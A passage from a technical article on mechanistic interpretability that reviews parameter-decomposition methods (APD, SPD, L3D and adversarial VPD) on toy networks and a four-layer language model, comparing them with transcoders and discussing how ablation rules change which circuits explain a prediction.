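| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

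APD's components point in the right direction but are 7% to 11% too short. A likely cause is its simplicity loss, which falls when a component shrinks, even if its rank stays the same. A forum post, *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps*, identifies this dependence on scale and suggests that removing it helps in some cases. SPD penalizes a piece's importance rather than its size, so its penalty doesn't favor smaller pieces.

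APD was also fragile. On the five-input network it worked only after an adjustment to how it computed attributions, and that adjustment didn't help elsewhere. SPD gave the same result from different random seeds. It started with 20 pieces and left 15 of them close to zero, so the correct number, five, didn't have to be specified in advance.

Components and features coincide in this network. Each component reads one input and writes the hidden direction that represents it, which is also the direction an ideal SAE would learn. They differ in how false readings are suppressed. When one input is on, the overlap between directions gives its neighbour in the pentagon a weak false reading. A dictionary needs its own threshold to keep the neighbour's feature off. The neighbour's component receives the same false reading, but the network's offset and ReLU remove it, so removing the component does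 not change the output and its causal importance is zero.

### Where features and components separate

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix between the two layers, which copies the hidden vector. The hidden layer still represents five inputs, and a transcoder trained on the copying step could have five features or many more. SPD still found five components for W, but it found only two for the identity matrix, and the network needed both on almost every input. In the larger network, SPD found 40 components for W and 10 for the identity matrix, whereas APD failed on these networks.

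The identity matrix doesn't split into five because pieces that each copy one of the pentagon's directions to itself add up to 2.5 times the identity. Each piece therefore has to shrink to 40% of its size to make the sum right. The piece for the first input then supplies only 40% of that input's vector, and the other four have to supply the rest, so none of them can be removed.

The two pieces SPD finds have no separate meanings, since many other pairs would also sum to the identity. The pieces also depend on the data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes a variant of SPD that explains the network only on inputs a researcher chooses. Given one of the five inputs, it returned a single piece that copies that input's direction, much as a feature would. Given three inputs, it returned the whole rank-two matrix.

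### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The pentagon network uses superposition for storage. The compressed-computation network was meant to show something harder, a layer that computes more functions than it has neurons. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each nonzero 1% of the time. A fixed random matrix maps them into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and one MLP with 50 ReLU neurons adds its output to the stream. The target for each input xᵢ is xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). Since the stream already carries xᵢ, the MLP only has to compute the 100 ReLUs.

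The trained network treats all 100 inputs about equally and spreads each one over several neurons. The obvious solution would instead give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. Spreading the inputs makes the output somewhat less accurate. For an input of 1, the network outputs about 1.6, where the right answer is 2.

APD was allowed up to 130 components and found one for each input. Each component used roughly the same neurons, in the same proportions, as the full network uses for that input. Removing a random half of the components hardly changed the output, as long as the component for the active input was kept. Ablating neurons could not isolate these components, because the network uses each neuron for many inputs.

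Some components also partly handled a second input, and adjusting k did not fix this. On average, one input is on at a time. With k = 1.28, APD nearly always had enough components for the inputs present, but it often had more than it needed and spread one input's computation over several. Setting k = 1 reduced this spreading, but more components then fully handled two inputs.

SPD also divided the MLP's input matrix, W_in, into 100 pieces, one per input, without the mixing. APD had split the output matrix, W_out, by input too, into about 100 components, but SPD found 50 pieces in W_out that were active together whichever input was on, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's answer was wrong because k was badly chosen.

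They had not known in advance which answer to expect for W_out, so it was not a test against a known mechanism. SPD's result also depends on the weight on the importance penalty. If the weight is too low, several pieces of W_in serve one input. If it is too high, W_out breaks into roughly one piece per input, much as it did under APD, but the importance values then fall far below 1 and the output gets noticeably worse, which is a good reason to reject the split.

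The two matrices probably differ because W_in reads from 1,000 dimensions, where 100 directions can be almost at right angles to each other, while W_out reads from 50 neurons, where 100 patterns of activity have to overlap. A piece of W_out made for one input would therefore respond to many others, and because no ReLU follows W_out to remove those responses, they would reach the output.

### Parts that cross layers

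In another version of the network, the 50 neurons are split between two successive MLPs. APD found components that each handle one input using neurons from both layers, though more of them mixed two inputs than in the single-layer network. Each of SPD's pieces belongs to one matrix. SPD found 100 pieces in each layer's input matrix, and the researchers grouped those that served the same input. This was easy because they knew the inputs, but grouping the pieces of a real network would require an automatic method. The two output matrices together behaved as one component of rank 50.

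SPD also worked on a three-layer version with 102 inputs and 51 neurons, while APD struggled with more than two layers. SPD's results on the deeper networks still varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, SPD's components contributed slightly too much through each neuron, for unknown reasons.

The APD team wrote one network's weights by hand to approximate four curves, each with its own ten neurons, typically scattered across the layers. The right components were therefore these four groups of neurons. APD mostly put the weights in the right groups, but even in the best of many runs it put some in the wrong one. Small changes in the settings led to very different results.

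A minimal decomposition can also leave out real mechanisms. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* tests this with a small attention network trained so that either of its two layers could copy a number on its own. The decomposition missed many of the attention components because one working version of the mechanism was enough to reproduce the output. Someone using such a decomposition to erase a fact from a model could leave a second copy of that fact in place.

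### Doubts about the known answer

The compressed-computation network may not do what its designers thought. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its good performance to a side effect of the random embedding. The 100 directions in the stream are only nearly at right angles, so each input leaks a little into the outputs for the others. The MLP can reduce its error by correcting the leak. Its task is therefore equivalent to learning

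y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs.

The obvious solution, with 50 perfect ReLUs and 50 missing ones, has an average error of 0.0833 per input. The trained network had a lower error only when M was present. When Bhagat and colleagues continued training the network without M, its error returned to that of the obvious solution. For small M, performance also improved as M grew. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that M favours. A network built by hand from M alone also beat the obvious solution but did worse than the trained network, so part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

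The weight decompositions may still be correct, since they describe the weights the network has, whatever those weights are for. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* repeated the ordinary decomposition on all the inputs and again found 100 components in W_in. Its targeted method, given only three of the inputs, found exactly three. But the designers expected one component per input because of the task they thought they had set. That task turned out to include mixing the inputs, so finding one component per input is weaker evidence that the decompositions are correct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that nobody has tested whether these methods can separate a network's real circuits from interference when the interference is known.

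Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide a better test in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the connection that carried the leak and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. This penalizes large errors much more, so ignoring half of the inputs is a bad strategy. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, whereas the same network trained on squared error still ignored half of them.

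Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does this. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved the activity produced by one input onto another input's neurons, the strongest output was the one for the second input every time. Weights built from three numbers and the list of which neurons belong to which input give a loss within 13% of the trained network's. They plan to try APD and SPD on the network but have not yet reported results.

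### Dividing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) proposed L3D, a method that doesn't require the parts to sum to the weights. L3D takes an input, picks a second one at random, and measures how far apart the two outputs are. It then computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights, which shows how to change the weights to move the first output towards the second or away from it. L3D does this for many pairs and learns a set of low-rank directions, called subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild any one gradient. A subnetwork is thus a way of changing the weights that affects the outputs for some inputs but not others.

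On the pentagon network, L3D found one subnetwork per input, as APD and SPD did, although Chrisman and colleagues had set the number of subnetworks to five. The reconstructed gradients were off by 19%, an error they attribute to interference between inputs.

In a second network, ten inputs passed through five hidden units to produce weighted sums of the inputs. L3D found a subnetwork for each input, and the weights recovered from these subnetworks correlated closely with the true weights (r² = 0.92). In a third network, the inputs came in groups of five that were always active together, and L3D found one subnetwork per group rather than one per input.

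The hardest toy network squared each of its five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D again found a subnetwork for each input, but with an error of 32%. When it was allowed only three subnetworks, it covered only three of the inputs. Changing the weights along one subnetwork mostly affected the matching output, though large enough changes also disturbed the others. L3D relies on gradients, which describe only what happens near the current weights, so removing a whole subnetwork may disturb the other outputs too.

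Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. With 100 subnetworks, the error was 40%. Many of the subnetworks seemed to have a recognizable role, such as completing "Thank" with "you" or supplying a second character's name after "Lily and", but there was no known answer to compare them with.

### The first transformers

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The original method predicts a piece's importance from its response at one token position. In a transformer, the same word can matter at one position and not at another, so they added a small attention layer that gives the importance predictor information from the other tokens.

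The first test had a largely known answer. A special token appears twice in a sequence, the second time at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. A network with two attention layers can do this in two steps. The first layer stores information about the special token at the position right after it. The second layer uses that information to locate this position and copy its content to the final position.

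SPD found one component in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. It found 11 in the second layer's value matrix, with about five active at a time, presumably because one direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed network's outputs were almost identical to the original's, even though its attention patterns matched less well in the first layer (a divergence of 0.385) than in the second (0.002).

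Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, which state that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD used 96 components. In the first MLP, two of these were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Weakening the original weights along these components' directions made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected the step from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

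A decomposition that only has to reproduce two sentences can succeed with invented components, such as ones in the last layer that write the two answers directly. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some layers at a time, so that an invented component would often have to work alongside the original weights. Two sentences also produce only a few of the activations a model can have, so they don't constrain what a component does with the others.

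*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* illustrates this with the pentagon network. A decomposition trained on one input gets that input's column right and fills in the others arbitrarily. The study also decomposed a 12-layer language model in the same way, on two short lines of Python, and removing any of the resulting components badly disrupted the model on other text. Christensen and Smith saw no such disruption, but they edited GPT-2's weights along each component's directions instead of subtracting the component itself. Their result is better evidence that those directions matter for the two facts than that the components are exact pieces of GPT-2's weights.

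## A four-layer language model divided by its weights

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published a decomposition that had to work on ordinary text, whereas Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 only had to reproduce two sentences. They trained a four-layer language model on the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code, and divided all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. The model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them in those matrices. The rest form the table that converts tokens to vectors and back, which they did not divide. They call their method adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) because another method was already called APD.

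### From random masks to a search for the worst ones

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one components, causal importances g, and masks, which can take any value between g and 1. SPD's random masks were enough for toy networks, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that they missed serious faults when used on language models.

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 components have an importance of zero and each shifts one logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. With all of them in place, the shifts cancel. Random masks typically move the logit by about 0.3, because most of the shifts still cancel. But a mask that removes every downward shift and keeps every upward one would move it by 50, and random sampling would almost never produce that mask.

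VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the masks to make the output worse while keeping each one between g and 1. Starting a new search for every batch of training text would be slow, so VPD carries its settings over from one batch to the next and takes three more steps each time. These adversarial masks get half of the weight in the reconstruction loss. Random masks get the other half, mainly to stop training from stalling early on. In a control run without the adversarial half, the model predicted text noticeably worse when the supposedly unneeded components were almost fully off.

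The second addition is a penalty on components that the model needs often. A rank-one component can still do several jobs. In one theoretical construction, a layer 21 neurons wide implements 64 circuits, only one of which is ever active at a time. Groups of eight circuits start or end on the same neurons, and the eight rank-one matrices in a group add up to another rank-one matrix. SPD's importance penalty is the same for the eight matrices as for their sum, since one component is in use either way. VPD breaks the tie with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. If every importance is 0 or 1, and the model needs a component at n positions in a batch, the component adds an amount proportional to

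n log₂(1 + n)

Splitting a component used at 1,000 positions into two used at 500 positions each lowers the total penalty from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula by description length. An error in a frequently used component does damage at more positions, so describing that component adequately takes more bits. But they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and they say they lack a principled, general measure of how simple a component is. Rank and frequency stand in for such a measure, and they concern only the weights in use. An explanation of the computation also has to cover the nonlinear steps between those weights.

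VPD also turns the gap between the components and the original weights into a component of its own:

Δ = W − Σ u vᵀ

By definition, the components and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. Some remainder is unavoidable in the query and key matrices, which are 768 by 768 but get only 512 components each. Because the remainder can have any rank, it could contain computation that the components should capture. VPD therefore fixes its importance at zero everywhere, lets the adversarial search remove any fraction of it, and penalizes its size.

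The network that predicts the importances is larger too. VPD replaces SPD's tiny predictors with a single transformer that receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every token position, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to divide. With that much information, the predictor could encode the model's output in its choice of components. Bushnaq and colleagues report that almost perfect reconstruction is easy to reach if training only requires the selected components to work without the others.

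### Why a lookup table fails

The extreme case is a decomposition with one made-up component for each input in the data. Each component is any low-rank set of weights that reproduces the model's output exactly on its own input, and it has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. A leftover component, with an importance of 0 on every input, accounts for the difference from the real weights. The components therefore sum to the original weights, and only one is active at a time. But anyone could build this decomposition without looking inside the model, and it would be useless on a new input.

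The flaw appears even in a network with a single weight, which doubles its input. Suppose the data contain 1,000 inputs and each gets a private component of weight 2. The components must sum to the network's weight, so the leftover component is 2 − 2,000 = −1,998. The output is right if only the input's own component is on. But components with an importance of zero are supposed to be removable in any combination, so any of them may also stay on. The network multiplies its input by 4 if one other input's component stays on, and by −1,996 if the leftover component does, so the importances of zero were wrong.

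The same rule allows explanations of single inputs to be combined. Let S₁ be the set of components that the model needs on one input, and S₂ the set it needs on another. A network built from both sets should still give the right output on both inputs, because the components each set adds are unnecessary on the other input. Combining two entries of the lookup table gives the wrong output on both. The frequency penalty makes the rule more important, because without the rule the penalty would favor cutting any widely used mechanism into narrow slices. In practice, the protection against this depends on how well training enforces the rule.

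### What the selected components recover

VPD had 38,912 components available and used 9,972, counting those with an average importance above one in a million. SVD could return up to 18,432 for the same matrices. The first layer used 3,709 components and the second used 848, including 15 in its query matrix. On average, 205 components across the whole model had an importance above zero at a given token position, about 2% of those in use.

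The table gives the model's loss under several masking rules, all of which leave out the remainder. The loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it first reached the same loss.

| Components kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
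| All, with random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached less than an eighth of the way through its training. Random masks raise it only to 2.84. They leave the components with an importance of zero at half strength on average instead of removing them, so together these "unneeded" components still contribute something to the predictions.

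These figures compare well with the little other researchers have published. The 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced a single layer, while VPD recovers 8% to 27% with all 24 matrices masked. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ greatly in size and may not have been trained equally efficiently.

### Long searches break the decomposition

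After training, Bushnaq and colleagues ran new adversarial searches on batches of 128 texts. They measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as those probabilities diverge.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

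Goodfire, the company that led the work, notes that setting every weight matrix to zero gives a divergence of about 67. A search of 320 steps does more than half as much damage, even though it can't alter any component with an importance of 1. After 20 steps, the model still writes text that is not entirely nonsense. By the strict definition, however, many of the importances must be too low.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is undesirable. A network that computes in superposition has many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, and a search can keep the noise that pushes in one direction and remove the rest, as in the example with 10,000 small shifts. Counting all those circuits as important would make every explanation enormous. However, their search had to use the same adversarial settings for all 128 texts, a restriction they chose so that it would find systematic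 faults instead of noise specific to one text. Noise is therefore a weak explanation for a collapse this large, and they expect that much better robustness is possible.

They can't yet say how much robustness is enough. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the components used only in biological text, which is unlikely to match a worst-case mask. This standard may be adequate for editing, but it gives less support to the claim that the other components aren't involved in the computation. The choice of standard also affects explanations of single predictions. The circuit for one pronoun has six components or 150, depending on whether it has to survive an adversarial search.

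### Sparsity compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model's MLPs, both per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can write to the outputs of several layers. They then replaced all four MLPs with transcoders at once and measured how much the loss rose.

Counting active parts fairly is hard because an MLP has two matrices, and VPD needs components in both to do the work of one transcoder. Each component also has 3,840 numbers, compared with 1,536 for a per-layer feature. The researchers therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD had the lower loss at a given sparsity by all three measures.

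This comparison was uneven because VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had been trained to copy each MLP's output, including details that might not affect the prediction. When Bushnaq and colleagues retrained the transcoders on the final output, VPD's general advantage disappeared. With 16 active features per layer, per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

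But the loss with the retrained transcoders depended heavily on how the researchers inserted them. A transcoder can receive the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from transcoders in earlier layers. Per-layer transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could accumulate. Those trained with accumulated errors raised it by as little as 0.32 when tested with them, and by 1.6 to 2.2 when tested on the original activations. The loss varied less for transcoders trained one layer at a time, which raised it by 0.13 to 0.19 individually and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

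VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all these tests. An exact copy of each MLP would give much the same result in every test, so the swings in the retrained transcoders' results suggest that they had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying the MLPs. VPD's stability has two likely sources, which the experiment can't separate. Its components are pieces of the original weights and pass through the original nonlinearities. Its training also masks random subsets of the matrices, so it encounters many mixtures of altered and unaltered layers, whereas each transcoder was trained under a single condition.

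The methods were closer on how coherent their parts are. This was measured with an intruder test, in which a language model saw a few passages where a part is active and one where it isn't, and had to pick out the odd one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD components scored about as well as transcoders trained on MLP outputs and better than those trained on the final output, provided that only importances above 0.1 counted as active. With a threshold of zero, the components scored much lower. The higher threshold is reasonable, since dropping importances below 0.1 raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because "active" meant that the feature responds for transcoders and that the model needs the component for VPD.

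### More capacity does not produce more components

VPD differs most clearly from transcoders when the dictionary grows. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of components, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (This count includes components active at least once per million tokens, so it differs from the 9,972 above.) Sparsity and reconstruction also hardly changed, so the extra components went unused. When the transcoders grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, nearly all the new features were used.

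To check whether the new features were fragments of old ones, the researchers compared output directions across sizes and counted any cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one match in the large one. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of components had more than one match in the largest. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD components have few close matches between runs of any kind, so few could have more than one. The flat count is better evidence that VPD does not split its components.

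When the importance penalty was too heavy, SPD split the output matrix of the hundred-function toy network into about one piece per input. In the later work, Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to a mathematical error that let importances fall slightly below zero, and the splitting largely disappeared once they corrected it.

### The components change between runs

A method can find a similar number of components in each run even if the components differ. To check for this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, matched each component to the most similar one in another run, and averaged the cosine similarities.

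| Parts compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder features, trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD reading directions (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD writing directions (u) | 0.48 |
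| VPD components as whole matrices | 0.28 |
| Untrained VPD components as whole matrices | 0.01 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so whole components are bound to score lower than the separate directions. Two components that pass the usual 0.7 threshold on both directions could score as low as 0.49. But the averages for the separate directions are also well below 0.7. An untrained decomposition scores about 0.13 on each, so training makes the runs more alike, though not enough for a typical component to reappear in another run. An average can't show whether some components recur exactly while others never do, as happened with GPT-2's SAE features.

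The training target seems to matter more here than the choice between weights and activations. Per-layer transcoders' scores fell from 0.81 to 0.44, slightly below VPD's, when they were trained on the final output. A loss on MLP outputs fixes what each layer must produce, but a loss on the final output lets the layers divide the computation in many ways.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much the low agreement matters. They point out that many different weight settings can solve the same task, and that one network may likewise have many equally good decompositions. If so, a component can be faithful to the network even though other components would be equally correct. But the low agreement does mean that a claim about a particular component, such as that it detects emoticons, applies only to one run of VPD until someone finds a matching component in another run.

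### Previous-token attention across several heads

The architecture divides attention into heads, and researchers have usually tried to explain it one head at a time. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* calls attention a persistent bottleneck because earlier methods could not automatically find computations that span several heads. VPD treats attention matrices like any other matrices, so its components can span more than one head.

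In this model, the six heads' query matrices are stacked into one matrix with 768 rows. A query component reads one direction from the residual stream and writes 768 numbers, 128 for each head. If all the large numbers were in one head's section, the component would belong to that head. Bushnaq and colleagues studied the second layer closely and found no query or key component that belonged to a single head. This is only weak evidence that the computations are spread across heads, because VPD's training does not favour components that stay within one.

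Stronger evidence comes from following how the components direct attention. Before normalization, the score that a head gives to an earlier position is a sum over pairs of query and key components. Each pair contributes

(v_q · x)(u_q · R u_k)(v_k · x′)

Here x is the vector at the current position and x′ the vector at the earlier one, u_q and u_k are the sections that belong to the head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The outer factors measure how strongly the two components respond to the text. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so researchers can calculate how a pair's influence changes with distance before running the model on a prompt, although Bushnaq and colleagues used data to determine the usual sign of that influence.

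Like many language models, this one has a head that looks specialized for the preceding token. Head 1 of the second layer gives that token about 60% of its attention, but other heads in the layer also give it a substantial share. The main candidates for the cause are one query component and one key component, which have the largest weights of their kinds in the layer. The model needs them at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively. Both have their largest section in head 1 and sizeable sections in other heads. In several heads, the pair's middle factor is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

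To test this, the researchers removed query components and measured average attention at each distance. Removing the candidate sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any of the others had no distinguishable effect. When the researchers subtracted the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts, every head that had attended moderately or strongly to recent tokens stopped attending to them.

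The subtraction matters because the same query component also works with a different key component, which the model needs at 16% of positions. That pair directs attention to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks, at distances that vary from head to head. Removing the query component disrupts both behaviours, whereas subtracting one pair's contribution isolates the attention to recent tokens. Both tests measured where the heads attend, not how much the model's predictions depend on that attention.

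Dividing the layer by heads would therefore give a different account. Removing head 1 would leave the other heads' attention to the preceding token intact, and would also remove whatever head 1 does with the other 40% of its attention. The term "the previous-token head" identifies where the behaviour is strongest, but the query and key components better describe what produces it.

Heads may still be useful parts for describing what information moves. Each head's value and output matrices copy at most 128 dimensions of the stream. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces read by the heads involved in previous-token attention, and found about as much overlap as expected by chance, or slightly less. The behaviour may be spread over several heads because together they can copy more about the previous token than one head could. The researchers call this evidence weak.

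Another query component in the same layer matches a head much more closely. It responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and nearly all its weight is in head 3, with a smaller share in head 5. The component responds strongly to "is" in most sentences, but it is usually causally important only when a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier. In those cases a matching key component also responds, and the pair can change where the head attends. The mechanism is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

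### Constant use, grouping and scale

The two previous-token components are in use almost everywhere. VPD tells parts apart by when they are needed, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged in an online discussion that it would have trouble with a layer in which many circuits are in use at every position. One reader worried that the circuits most worth finding, such as any that steer a long text towards a goal, would be active on many tokens. The researchers replied that, in theory, separation becomes much easier as soon as the circuits are not all in constant use.

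Like SPD, VPD leaves larger mechanisms to be assembled afterwards. A separate procedure groups components that the model tends to need at the same position. It can miss the connection between a query component and its key component, because the two often do their work at different positions, as with "is" and an earlier "it". Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully and seldom used it, because most single components were interpretable without it. Grouping afterwards also makes the adversarial test stricter than it needs to be, because the search can remove half of a mechanism and keep the other half, even if the two would make more sense as one part.

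All the detailed results come from one small model. The researchers also saw no splitting in an even smaller model trained on simple stories. In the main model, they redirected one component to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, an example they chose because it looked easy. *Weights Read and Write Features* reports that VPD's components become uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing in larger models.

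## A pronoun prediction explained by six components or by 150

Even when researchers agree on the candidate parts, which of them make up an explanation depends on the ablation rule. Bushnaq and colleagues found this when they used VPD's components to explain single predictions. After "The princess lost", their four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The model typically uses hundreds of components on a short prompt like this, so they looked for only those that matter for predicting "her". They left the components unchanged and learned new causal importances, with a penalty for keeping components and a reward for a high probability on "her".

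They did this under two rules. With a fixed mask, the model runs only with each component multiplied by its importance. With adversarial masks, the circuit has to work under random masks and the worst mask found by a four-step search, much as in VPD's training. The circuit had six components under the fixed mask and 150 under the adversarial masks. The table shows the probability of the right word when only the circuit is protected.

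| Prediction | Original model | Components in the circuit | Fixed mask | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 0.586 | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 0.586 | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 0.512 | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Pruning with random masks alone left 14 components, and that circuit also fell below 0.0005 under attack.

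The six components form two pathways. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female: two in the first MLP respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer copy the result to the position of "lost". Removing the last of these four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other two components are in the third layer's MLP, where they respond to the verb and raise the score of a pronoun. The same two pathways are the strongest in the 150-component circuit, so both rules identify the same main contributors to "her" but differ on everything else. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the six components do not suppress computations that would predict other words, but they did not try to explain the full circuit.

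They also treat the small circuits' high scores as a warning, because a circuit that accurately describes the model should be about as uncertain as the model. But the 150-component circuit scores even higher under a fixed mask. The pruning rewarded predicting the right word rather than matching the model, so either circuit could score higher by dropping components that favour other words.

The masks alone do not explain the gap between six components and 150. The penalty on importance also differed, with a weight of 1.0 in the fixed-mask run and 0.09 in the adversarial one, so a lighter penalty might have left more than six components in the fixed-mask run. The count of 150 is not final, because the circuit still loses probability after a four-step search, and longer searches did far more damage to the decomposition as a whole.

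### Circuits for similar prompts

The 160-component circuit for "The prince lost his crown" and the 150-component circuit for the princess sentence share 95 components at the same word positions. These include the pathway that responds to the verb but, as expected, not the one that carries femaleness.

On the prince prompt, the fixed mask again leaves six components in two pathways, but none of them is among the six it kept on the princess prompt. Two of them respond to "lost" in the first MLP, and on the princess prompt the same two feed the third-layer pair that the fixed mask kept. The fixed mask therefore kept different parts of a shared pathway on the two prompts. Someone who compared only the small circuits could conclude that the model handles the two sentences with entirely different components.

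The small circuits can still suggest useful hypotheses. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on the princess sentence with only the six components from the prince sentence, it predicted "his". Some of those components also have a weak gender preference. Together, these findings suggest that the model defaults to a male pronoun unless something marks the subject as female.

A prediction about brackets gives stronger evidence against the fixed mask. On "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and adversarial pruning leaves 158 components. Removing the second attention layer's output components at "v" from the full model cuts the probability to 0.015. Removing them from the circuit cuts it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but under a fixed mask it stays at about 1.000. An ordinary ablation of the original model is enough to show that the fixed mask is wrong here, without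 using an adversary.

### Two backups and two cancelling parts

Two small invented networks show how the rules can give different results. In the first, parts p and q each send a signal of 1, and the output is p + q or 1, whichever is smaller. The output is therefore 1 with either or both parts in place, and 0 with neither. In the second, a main part contributes 5, part r adds 2 and part s subtracts 2. The output is 5 with all three parts and also 5 without r and s, but it is 3 if only r is missing and 7 if only s is missing.

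| Rule | Which backups count | Which cancelling parts count |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one part at a time from the full network | neither | both |
| Find the smallest set that works with everything else off | p or q | neither |
| Find the smallest set that works whatever happens to the rest | p or q | both |
| Find the smallest set whose removal destroys the output | both | neither |

The choice between p and q is arbitrary. If a researcher removes parts one at a time and keeps each removal that does no harm, the backup tested first is removed and the other stays. Adversarial masks don't settle the choice, because protecting either one keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to the other. They do detect the cancelling pair, since a search can remove r and keep s.

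Even if a circuit must have no spare parts, its size can depend on whether parts are removed one at a time or together. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. One part carries x₂, two carry x₁, two carry x₁ XOR x₂ (which is 1 when the inputs differ), and one is always 0. The network combines all six by XOR, which leaves x₂. A circuit with only the x₂ part and the two x₁ parts also outputs x₂. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, but removing both x₁ parts leaves it right. A search that tries one removal at a time would therefore stop at three parts when one is enough.

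One x₁ part and one x₁ XOR x₂ part together also produce x₂ exactly, and removing either one breaks the circuit. This circuit shares no parts with the one made up of the x₂ part alone. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, so choosing between them in an ablation study requires another criterion, such as the smallest number of parts.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find all the backups. Most circuit searches start from a normal run and corrupt parts of it, which reveals parts that must work together but keeps at most one of several backups. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring parts reveals all the backups but keeps at most one of several parts that must work together. In the backup example, restoring either p or q brings the output from 0 back to 1, so this search finds both.

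Chen and colleagues run both searches. They treat connections found only by corruption as AND gates, connections found only by restoration as OR gates, and connections found by both as additive. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically linked backup routes for the same function. If the two searches aren't equally sensitive, additive connections end up in the wrong group. The method also shows why "the minimal circuit" is ambiguous. The smallest set that reproduces a behaviour includes one route from each OR gate, but the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every route.

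### Compensation in language models

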